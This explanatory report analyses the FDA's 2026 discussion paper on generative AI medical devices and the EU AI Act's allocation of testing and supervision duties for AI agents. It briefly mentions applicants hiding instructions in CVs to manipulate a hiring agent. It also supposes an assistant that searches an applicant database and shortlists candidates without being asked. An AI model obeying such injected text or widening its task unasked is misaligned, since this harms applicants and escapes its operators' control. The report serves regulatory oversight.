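The FDA wants tests to cover "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the foundation model alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, so it has a stake in the outcome.) Covington adds that the device maker has to do this testing even if another company trained the model.

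The law firm WSGR concludes that benchmark results for a model alone are unlikely to prove that a device built on it is competent, which is consistent with the evidence on scaffolds. For the hypothetical prescription agent, Company C would be responsible for the evidence on the whole agent, which the FDA would review. The proposal would place no duty on Company A, which supplies the model.

This applies only if the agent is legally a medical device, and Covington notes that the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) gives a rough guide for agents. Software that coordinates care or drafts clinical notes may fall outside the FDA's device rules, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may fall inside them. Renewing a blood thinner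 without a doctor looks clinically significant, yet the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene in Doctronic's service in Utah. It is therefore uncertain whether C would ever have to follow these ideas.

It is also unclear whether any generative AI device has been through FDA review. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational exterior around a fixed protocol. C could build its agent the same way, using a language model for the conversation with the patient and ordinary rules for the renewal decision. The rules would be easier to test, but they would still depend on the model to record the patient's answers correctly.

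### Placing a function on the risk grid

The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier functions, and it suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which has four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs someone to act, for instance by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
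- It takes action entirely on its own.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics relays, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose is high risk, even though the device only provides information. Among devices that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

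The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. Because a chat can begin with general information and drift into advice, the agency would consider how realistic conversations develop. It may rate functions for patients as riskier than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check an answer. For a device that decides when someone needs urgent care, it would count both missed emergencies and needless hospital trips as harms.

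The prescription agent's place on this grid, and so how much evidence C needs, depends on the clinics' permissions and the list of drugs. The agent acts on its own if the clinics let it send orders directly to the pharmacy, and under supervision if a clinician must approve each order. A mistaken renewal of an allergy spray would rarely do serious harm, whereas a mistaken renewal of apixaban could contribute to a dangerous bleed. C might do well to start with the lower-risk drugs.

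C would still have to guess how much evidence to provide. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified what testing each region of the grid would require. The FDA also hasn't explained how the grid relates to the three risk classes that US law already uses for devices.

### The ten benchmarking elements

Testers of ordinary medical software usually try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. For generative AI, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for that to be practical, according to the discussion paper, as quoted by RAPS.

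The FDA's alternative borrows from how doctors are trained. Examiners can't test a doctor on every case the doctor will meet, so they test a range of competencies, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. Similarly, a device would first go through benchmarking (standard tests outside clinical care) and then clinical confirmation under realistic conditions. The FDA lists ten benchmarking elements, and the device's maker, called the sponsor, would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk.

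| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to hidden instructions, manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | No false confidence about contested or outdated information |
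| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, no premature conclusions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording that patients understand, empathy, no pressure, no encouragement of blind trust |
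| Generalisability | Reliability | Steady results across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

The agentic element applies only to devices that plan and carry out several steps. For the prescription agent, the hardest step to undo is sending the renewal to the pharmacy, so testers would check whether a person gets the chance to stop it. They would also feed the agent faulty tool results. This might have caught the apixaban failure, but only if somebody had thought to test brand names, and C would still have to come up with such cases itself.

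A sponsor would set its test methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Experts independent of both the sponsor and the model developer would judge the answers. A language model could judge them only if it met the same standard of independence. Under such rules, Utah would have known from the start which of Doctronic's two agreement figures counted.

The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks that many sponsors could use. Innolitics likes the idea because reviewers could compare scores across applications. But developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text, which may include a public test's questions and answers, and a good score would then show little about how well the model performs. To prevent this, independent bodies could keep test sets secret and run part of the testing, and the FDA has asked for views on that option.

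In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. Device makers already have to verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it meets its users' needs. Lenz's more serious objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write a specification for a device with variable outputs, even though the pass marks have to come from that specification.

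### Five approaches to clinical confirmation

A device can do well on benchmarks and still go wrong once real patients use it. The FDA describes five ways to check, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For the prescription agent, they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** C runs the agent on past renewal requests and compares the results with what clinicians decided.
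2. **Shadow deployment.** The agent processes live requests, but the people treating the patients don't see its output.
3. **Standardized patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, and one of them mentions taking Advil for a sore knee.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians assess how the agent handled real cases, with or without knowing whose decisions they are judging.
5. **Prospective study.** C designs a study in advance and follows new patients, perhaps assigning them at random to the agent or to a clinician.

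The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, but the less demanding alternatives have limits. Old records can't show how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked, and actors playing patients know what they are supposed to reveal.

The agency has not decided how many cases a sponsor needs or what the device should be compared with. It mentions the consensus of a panel of clinicians and the performance of a median clinician as possible comparisons. According to WSGR, it also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which could be a delayed review or no care at all. The choice could decide whether the prescription agent passes. An agent that misses an occasional drug interaction does worse than a careful panel, but possibly much better than leaving a patient to run out of a blood thinner while waiting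 for an appointment.

### A confidential file on the model

C can test its finished agent without knowing much about A's model. Those tests won't reveal where the training data came from, however, or which weaknesses A has already found. The FDA therefore suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File, which would extend a program it already runs for confidential information. Filing would be voluntary and would work roughly as follows:

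1. A sends the file directly to the FDA. A platform provider could also file.
2. The file describes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports and its known limitations. It includes health-related benchmark results, with figures for different groups of patients. It also covers safety guardrails, whether audit logs are available and what A promises to do about updates.
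3. The FDA keeps the file confidential, so C doesn't necessarily see it.
4. A gives C permission to refer to the file.
5. C refers to it in its own application, and the FDA's reviewers read the two together. Other companies that build on the model can do the same if A permits it.

The file would not authorise A's model for any medical use. Hall Render says C would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective as configured, for its intended users and purpose.

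Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the idea resembles the FDA's practice for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell a drug company what is in them or how it makes them, but the FDA needs to know this to assess a drug sold in them. The file for a model would likewise give the FDA information that the model's developer may not want to share with the company building a medical product on it.

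A capsule, however, is much easier to describe than a model. Its ingredients largely determine how it behaves, and its maker can keep producing the same one for years. A reviewer can tell far less from a model's architecture and training data about how it will answer a particular patient, and A may replace the model within months. The promises about updates may therefore be the most useful part of the file.

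Confidentiality also means that the FDA's reviewer may know about problems with the model that C doesn't, although C has to answer for the agent. For example, A might disclose in its file that the model tends to skip questions in long conversations. C could ask A for the same information in their contract, but A may be using a confidential file because it doesn't want to tell its customers.

The FDA itself is unsure whether model developers would take part. Innolitics reports that the agency refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A capsule maker that refuses to cooperate may lose a customer, but medical devices are probably a small part of a large model developer's business. The makers of generic dexamethasone were in a similar position to these developers.

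Innolitics hopes that cooperation could give a model developer a competitive advantage, since device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through review. That might persuade a developer that wants healthcare customers, but it would not help C if C had already built its agent on another company's model. EU law, by contrast, requires model developers to give certain information to companies that build on their models.

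The file would also leave out Company B, whose drug database was just as important to the apixaban failure as A's model. B might be able to use an ordinary device master file, but that would be voluntary too.

### When the developer changes the model

If A updates its model, C's product can change without C doing anything. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such a change and evaluate its effects, and when the maker should need the agency's permission.

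The FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to detect changes to the underlying model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for notice of changes and for version pinning, where the model's developer keeps a particular version available. In 2024, Innolitics also suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test should reveal a large change, but normal variation between runs could hide a small rise in a rare error for some time.

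C could evaluate an update by rerunning the original benchmarks and comparing the results with those it submitted to the FDA. It could do the same after changing its own prompts or guardrails.

The FDA has not settled when C would need permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes possibilities ranging from only documenting the change in C's internal quality system to getting FDA authorisation before putting the change into use.

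A predetermined change control plan falls between the two. The sponsor describes the changes it expects to make and can later make them without a new application. These plans suit a company that controls its own software. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance, and C can't describe a model that A hasn't built yet. C might be able to specify tests that any replacement model must pass, but if A withdrew the old version and the new one failed, C would have to find another model or take its agent off the market.

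Because a device may change a lot after it goes on sale, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty beforehand in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A sponsor might have to rerun its benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures only one version of the model in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The first point is good, but monitoring finds many errors only after they have affected patients. The trade therefore makes most sense where mistakes are minor or easy to reverse, which doesn't describe renewing apixaban without review very well.

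The FDA may not carry out this proposal. It has said before that data collected after launch could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience its device center has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the proposed monitoring may require new legal authority, while the proposed testing before launch seems to fit existing processes.

### What the commenters wanted

The public could comment until 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device firms commented.

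Groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But the prescription agent has several makers, and all of them depend on the clinics to report what happens to patients.

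The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and foundation model providers, raises the most detailed objections from business in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes as a way to think about risk, but it wants the FDA to use them only for managing risk and deciding what evidence a sponsor needs. It fears that the axes could otherwise become an unofficial classification system alongside the statutory one.

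The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries on the grid. If a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to much heavier requirements, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Prevor and Genus disputes suggest this fear is realistic. The Chamber proposes clear criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually with risk.

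The Chamber argues that a device function isn't riskier just because its user is a patient. It wants the FDA to look at what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person checks the output. By this reasoning, a pharmacist's review of each renewal would make the prescription agent somewhat less risky. The argument is weaker for a device that tells a patient directly to change a dose, because there may be nobody to check the instruction before the patient follows it.

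The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when to refer a case. The two sides may differ less in practice, because the FDA would also choose its tests according to the device's intended use.

Some of these disagreements predate the discussion paper. After a public meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

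Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, raised a different problem. Before the deadline, he told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper covers only medical devices. If the patient with the sore knee asked a general-purpose chatbot about taking Advil with apixaban, none of the proposed tests would necessarily apply, even if the chatbot ran on the same model as the clinics' agent.

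Another open question is who should monitor a device after it goes on sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". In an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, hospitals and medical groups also wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. MDMA, a lobby for device makers, replied that a locked model, meaning one that doesn't change by itself, might not need monitoring. If C builds its product on A's model, C can promise the FDA that the model is locked only if A has promised C not to change it.

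## How the EU AI Act divides testing among model developer, integrator and deployer

The FDA's master file would be voluntary for model developers. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, imposes legal duties on model developers and different ones on the companies that build on their models.

The Act has no special category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, roughly the legal name for a foundation model. The agent as a whole usually counts as an AI system too, because it has some kind of interface. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent running on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects. The model's developer must follow the rules for models, while the system's provider, normally the integrator, must follow the rules for systems,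 which also give the deployer a smaller set of duties. A company that assembles an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

The duties start at different times, partly because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists the main dates.

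| Party | What it must test | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | No compulsory safety evaluation, but it must document the model and inform integrators | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The model, including attempts to make it misbehave | 2 August 2025 |
| Integrator of a high-risk system | The whole system, before sale or first use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
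| Deployer of a high-risk system | Nothing in general, but it must monitor the system in use | The same dates as for the integrator |

The rules for models became enforceable in August 2026, a year after they began to apply (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission enforces them, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for systems.

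### Testing the model

The Act requires evaluation only for models with systemic risk, its term for models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. A model normally belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses and manage its risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

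Parts of the Code come close to describing an agent. Developers must consider how well the model acts on its own and plans over long periods, which tools it can access, how closely people supervise it and how it interacts with other AI systems.

The Code also requires testers to bring out as much of the model's ability as they can, for instance by improving its scaffold, tools and prompts. At a minimum, they must match both what a relevant attacker could do with the model and the scaffolding and tools it is likely to have in normal use. This should reduce the danger that a poor scaffold hides a harmful ability. But the Code doesn't require Company A to test Company C's prescription agent. If A has thousands of customers, it will probably choose a few typical scaffolds, and C's may be quite different.

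The EU GPAI Code of Practice generally expects independent outside evaluators to take part, with some exceptions. The developer must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This separates some evaluation duties, even though most of the people responsible will work for the same employer.

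Critics doubt that regulators can check the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. (The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for stricter AI rules.)

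Developers of less powerful models don't have to run these evaluations, but they must still tell integrators what a model can do and where its limits are. An integrator can itself become a model's provider if it changes the model enough, for example by retraining it heavily. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, its duties then cover only the modification. Writing prompts and connecting tools would not normally make an integrator the model's provider, because they leave the model unchanged.

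### Assessing the finished system

Most agents face few testing requirements as systems. A customer-service agent that issues refunds, for example, mainly has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Heavier requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. It is also normally high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example.

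Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. This process is called conformity assessment, and for a hiring agent it would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider states what the agent is for and identifies how it could harm people's health, safety or rights.
2. It tests the agent against measures and thresholds that it chose in advance, and reduces the risks it finds.
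3. It checks the data behind the agent, its accuracy, its resistance to errors and attacks, and whether a person can supervise it properly.
4. It documents all this, signs a declaration that the agent complies and registers it in an EU database.
5. It continues to monitor the agent after launch.

The provider of a hiring agent carries out the assessment itself, whereas many medical devices also need a notified body to assess them. The provider runs the tests, is responsible for the evidence and is the only party that has to review it before launch. But it must set its thresholds before it sees the results, which Doctronic's agreement with Utah didn't require.

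The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents from Europe's standards bodies, to define which tests are good enough. If a provider follows them, authorities presume that its system complies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published one standard in October 2026, but it covers how a company manages quality, and the others are still in development. The Future Society, a nonprofit, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That forecast was based on unfinished drafts, so it may prove too pessimistic.

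Testing on real people is another practical problem. The Act generally leaves companies free to test a system in the laboratory before launch. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that it also offers a regulated route for trials of high-risk systems in real conditions, which requires a written plan, registration, supervision by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved. A company that wants to try its agent on real job applicants may therefore need their consent first. Schnurr finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models, even though their developers often test new versions on the public.

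### Linked components as one system

An integrator might try to avoid a conformity assessment by dividing its agent into modules with limited tasks. One module could extract qualifications from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could draft the rejections. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, as long as they don't profile people, so each module might qualify on its own.

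In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed treating several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft expressly includes agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Modules that would be exempt on their own would lose the exemption. A component would stay outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the decision, which might be true of a module that books interview rooms.

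If the modules form one system, the provider has to assess them together. Testing each module alone would no longer be enough, and the provider would have a reason to look for failures like the one with apixaban.

Human approval counts for less in the draft than on the FDA's risk grid. A hiring agent remains high-risk even if a person approves each rejection, because its purpose is the same. Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the agent's task is narrow or preparatory. This makes it harder for a provider to escape the rules by adding a token approval step, but careful supervision doesn't lower the classification either.

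The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from the guidelines. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. In early December, only the draft had been published.

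### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that only uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have someone oversee the system, and monitor its performance. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Most private employers wouldn't have this duty. Uuk reports that the duty begins on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

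A deployer can also acquire the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text of that article as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
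- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help its successor. Before the amendment, the Act spoke only of necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The new text specifies that this includes, where relevant:

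- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is more useful to an integrator than the FDA's confidential master file would be, because under Article 25 the information goes to the company that has to test the new system and is responsible for it.

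However, the original provider doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act also protects trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that it contains no guidance on reconciling this protection with the duty to share.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component used in the system. The July amendment added models to this list. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

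The maker of a drug-interaction database like Company B's would therefore have a duty that it lacks under the FDA's proposal. In the apixaban case, though, B's manual already explained the empty list, so an agreement helps only if someone uses the information to design a test.

Suppliers that publish a tool or component under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even if their developers release them under such a licence. It makes sense for a volunteer who publishes code and has never heard of the companies using it, but it leaves more work to the integrator, which has to find the tool's weaknesses without help from the person who knows it best.

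### A general assistant becomes a hiring agent

Suppose a software company sells a general office assistant that can search files, read documents and send email. The assistant runs on another company's model, which has systemic risk. A retailer buys the assistant for all its staff, who use it to write reports and arrange meetings.

In 2028 the retailer's personnel department connects the assistant to the database of job applications and adds a CV-reading tool from another supplier. It writes instructions telling the assistant to rank applicants for shop jobs and send rejections to the bottom half. Although nobody has retrained the model or rewritten the assistant's code, the retailer has become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a similar recruiting tool and stresses that the change of purpose is the deciding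 factor.

| Party | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Evaluates the model for systemic risk | Does the same, with no duty to test hiring |
| Assistant company | Has no high-risk assessment to do, if hiring is outside the assistant's purpose | Gives the retailer documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has opted out |
| Supplier of the CV tool | Not involved | Makes a written agreement with the retailer, unless the tool is free and open-source |
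| Retailer | Has no system to assess | Tests the whole hiring agent, completes the conformity assessment and monitors the agent in use |

The retailer now has to do work that it probably bought the assistant to avoid. It should check whether the agent ranks similar applicants differently by sex, age or ethnic background, and whether the CV tool misreads foreign qualifications. It should also test how the agent responds when the tool returns nothing, and whether an applicant can get a high rank by hiding instructions in a CV. Its recruiters need to be able to recognise a bad ranking and overrule it.

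The developer's results can help with some of this, such as judging the risk of hidden instructions. But systemic-risk evaluations cover dangers such as help with cyberattacks, so they won't show whether the agent treats older applicants fairly.

How much help the retailer gets depends largely on how the assistant company described its product. Suppose the company advertised the assistant as suitable for almost any office task and never clearly excluded hiring. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, hiring would then be part of the assistant's intended purpose, particularly if that use was feasible and foreseeable. The assistant company would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and should have tested the assistant for hiring before selling it.

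If the assistant company consistently excluded hiring, it avoids those tests and may also refuse to help the retailer. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the assistant. Both benefits give a cautious company good reason to exclude every high-risk use, and a customer that ignores the exclusion then has to do all the testing with the least information. That may be fair to the assistant company, but it doesn't make the hiring agent safer for applicants.

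The retailer might still insist on a written agreement, because the assistant is now a component of its high-risk system and the rule on suppliers has no opt-out for restricted uses. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that has opted out of one duty can still owe the other, and the July amendment did not resolve the question.

The retailer's position is also unclear if its recruiters rank the applicants themselves and use the assistant only to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. Schnurr doubts that the Act gives a definite answer. If such use is enough to change the assistant's purpose, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk systems without noticing.

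If the retailer had set up the agent in early 2027, no conformity assessment would have been due yet. According to the Commission's draft, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the original law) only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards.

### Agents that change after the assessment

Article 25 assumes that someone decides to use a system for a new purpose, but an agent may take on a new purpose without anyone deciding that it should. A store manager could ask the general assistant to fix the staffing gap before Christmas, and it might search the application database and produce a shortlist of candidates without being asked to. Schnurr argues that the article is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their behaviour, and wants the Commission to say whether the assistant's provider or the organisation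 using it is responsible.

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, though general EU guidance on product rules lets a provider skip tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

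Some changes to a hiring agent are easy to classify. Schnurr thinks that a retailer would probably cross the line if it extended a system for screening applicants to promotions, fed it staff performance reviews and added analysis of applicants' videos. He is less sure about smaller changes:

- The retailer uses the same system for every job it advertises, where the original assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs.
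- It retrains the system each year on recent applications, which slightly shifts the results for different groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the system's predictions changes significantly.

An agent's provider will often face the last of these. It can try to cover future changes by describing them in the original assessment, much as a device maker would in an FDA change control plan. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but avoids repeating the process later, unless nobody could have described the change in advance, which is also a limit of the FDA's plans.

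Problems also arise when separate systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan for changes allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and may miss patients who are getting worse.

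No vendor has made a substantial modification, but the combination has become more dangerous. The Commission's draft passage on linked components may not solve this, because it deals with the list of sensitive uses, while these are medical products, and it is more about classification than about who should retest. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, but it may think of itself as a customer of four assessed products.

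Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies someone else's system to notify the original provider, so the provider may not hear about the change. A developer that supplies a model or assistant to many customers can hardly monitor all their uses either.

An agent's behaviour can drift while it runs, for instance as its memory fills up, even if no one installs an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its provider can't trace such drift. Their reasoning is sound, because a provider that doesn't know how its agent has changed can't show that the original assessment still applies. But the high-risk rules don't apply yet, so it is unknown how strictly authorities will interpret them on this point. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems,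 and of the people it affects.

Schnurr would rather keep routine updates outside the rules, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. To stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, he suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on their cumulative effect. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from a lenient reading of the rules, but the periodic check would add to their work, and his examples of unclear cases don't depend on anyone's commercial interests.

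The European Commission says the Act's definitions of a model and a system cover agents. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if necessary. It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating agents. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, was still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics.

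Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, and these should give more detailed answers. In its May draft on classification, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on the three ways of becoming a provider. The Article 25 guidelines did not appear to have been published by early December 2026, a year before the rules for hiring agents begin to apply.

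## Which European authority supervises an agent

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for models. An agent also counts as a system, and as a system it falls under either the AI Office or a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on sale meet EU rules.

Under Article 75 of the Act, as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 75*), which authority supervises an agent depends mainly on who built the model and the system. The AI Office alone supervises the system if it and its underlying general-purpose model were developed by one provider, or by two providers in the same "undertaking", roughly a corporate group. If the providers are unrelated, national authorities normally supervise the system, while the AI Office still supervises the model.

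### Exceptions and the platform rule

National authorities keep some systems even when one company built everything:

- systems related to products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6);
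- high-risk systems for the administration of justice, such as an agent that helps a judge research the law.

The exception for police, border and financial bodies is oddly worded. It covers systems that these bodies provide, so an agent that a model developer builds and sells to the police doesn't clearly qualify. The exception also refers to Article 74(6), which Ireland described as a provision on financial services in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of remarks from 21 member states. Lawmakers presumably meant this reference to limit only the financial part of the exception, but the sentence doesn't make that clear.

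Under a separate rule, the AI Office supervises any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The rule applies whoever provides the model, so the AI Office supervises a shopping agent inside a designated marketplace even if an unrelated company trained the model. On a literal reading, the four exceptions don't apply here, because they are attached only to the same-provider rule.

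The Commission already supervises these platforms under the Digital Services Act, and lawmakers wanted it to enforce both laws consistently. According to the amending law's explanatory recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first step is to examine the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires of a platform. But the Commission needs the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other, which reduces the benefit of having a single enforcer.

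Under both rules, the AI Office has exclusive power over providers, and over deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same undertaking. If a retailer uses a model developer's own hiring agent, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the retailer.

### What the 2024 text left open

The original Act already had a same-provider test. If the same provider developed both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office had "powers to monitor and supervise" that system, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*. But the provision didn't make those powers exclusive, so a national authority could have investigated the same agent. It also didn't mention corporate groups. A company that trained its models in one subsidiary and built its agents in another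 could have argued that the test didn't apply.

The Commission proposed exclusive supervision in November 2025. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, it reasoned that fragmented national oversight would not work well because these systems are complex and cross borders. The recitals add that the Commission already had sole power over models, and that lawmakers wanted more coherence between the supervision of models and of systems. This reasoning makes sense for an assistant sold in all 27 member states but is less convincing for an agent built for customers in one country.

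The amendment also lets the AI Office demand information, inspect business premises, order a company to preserve data, order access to an AI system and appoint independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to rely on the provider's own test results when it evaluates a system. A company that refuses to cooperate risks penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

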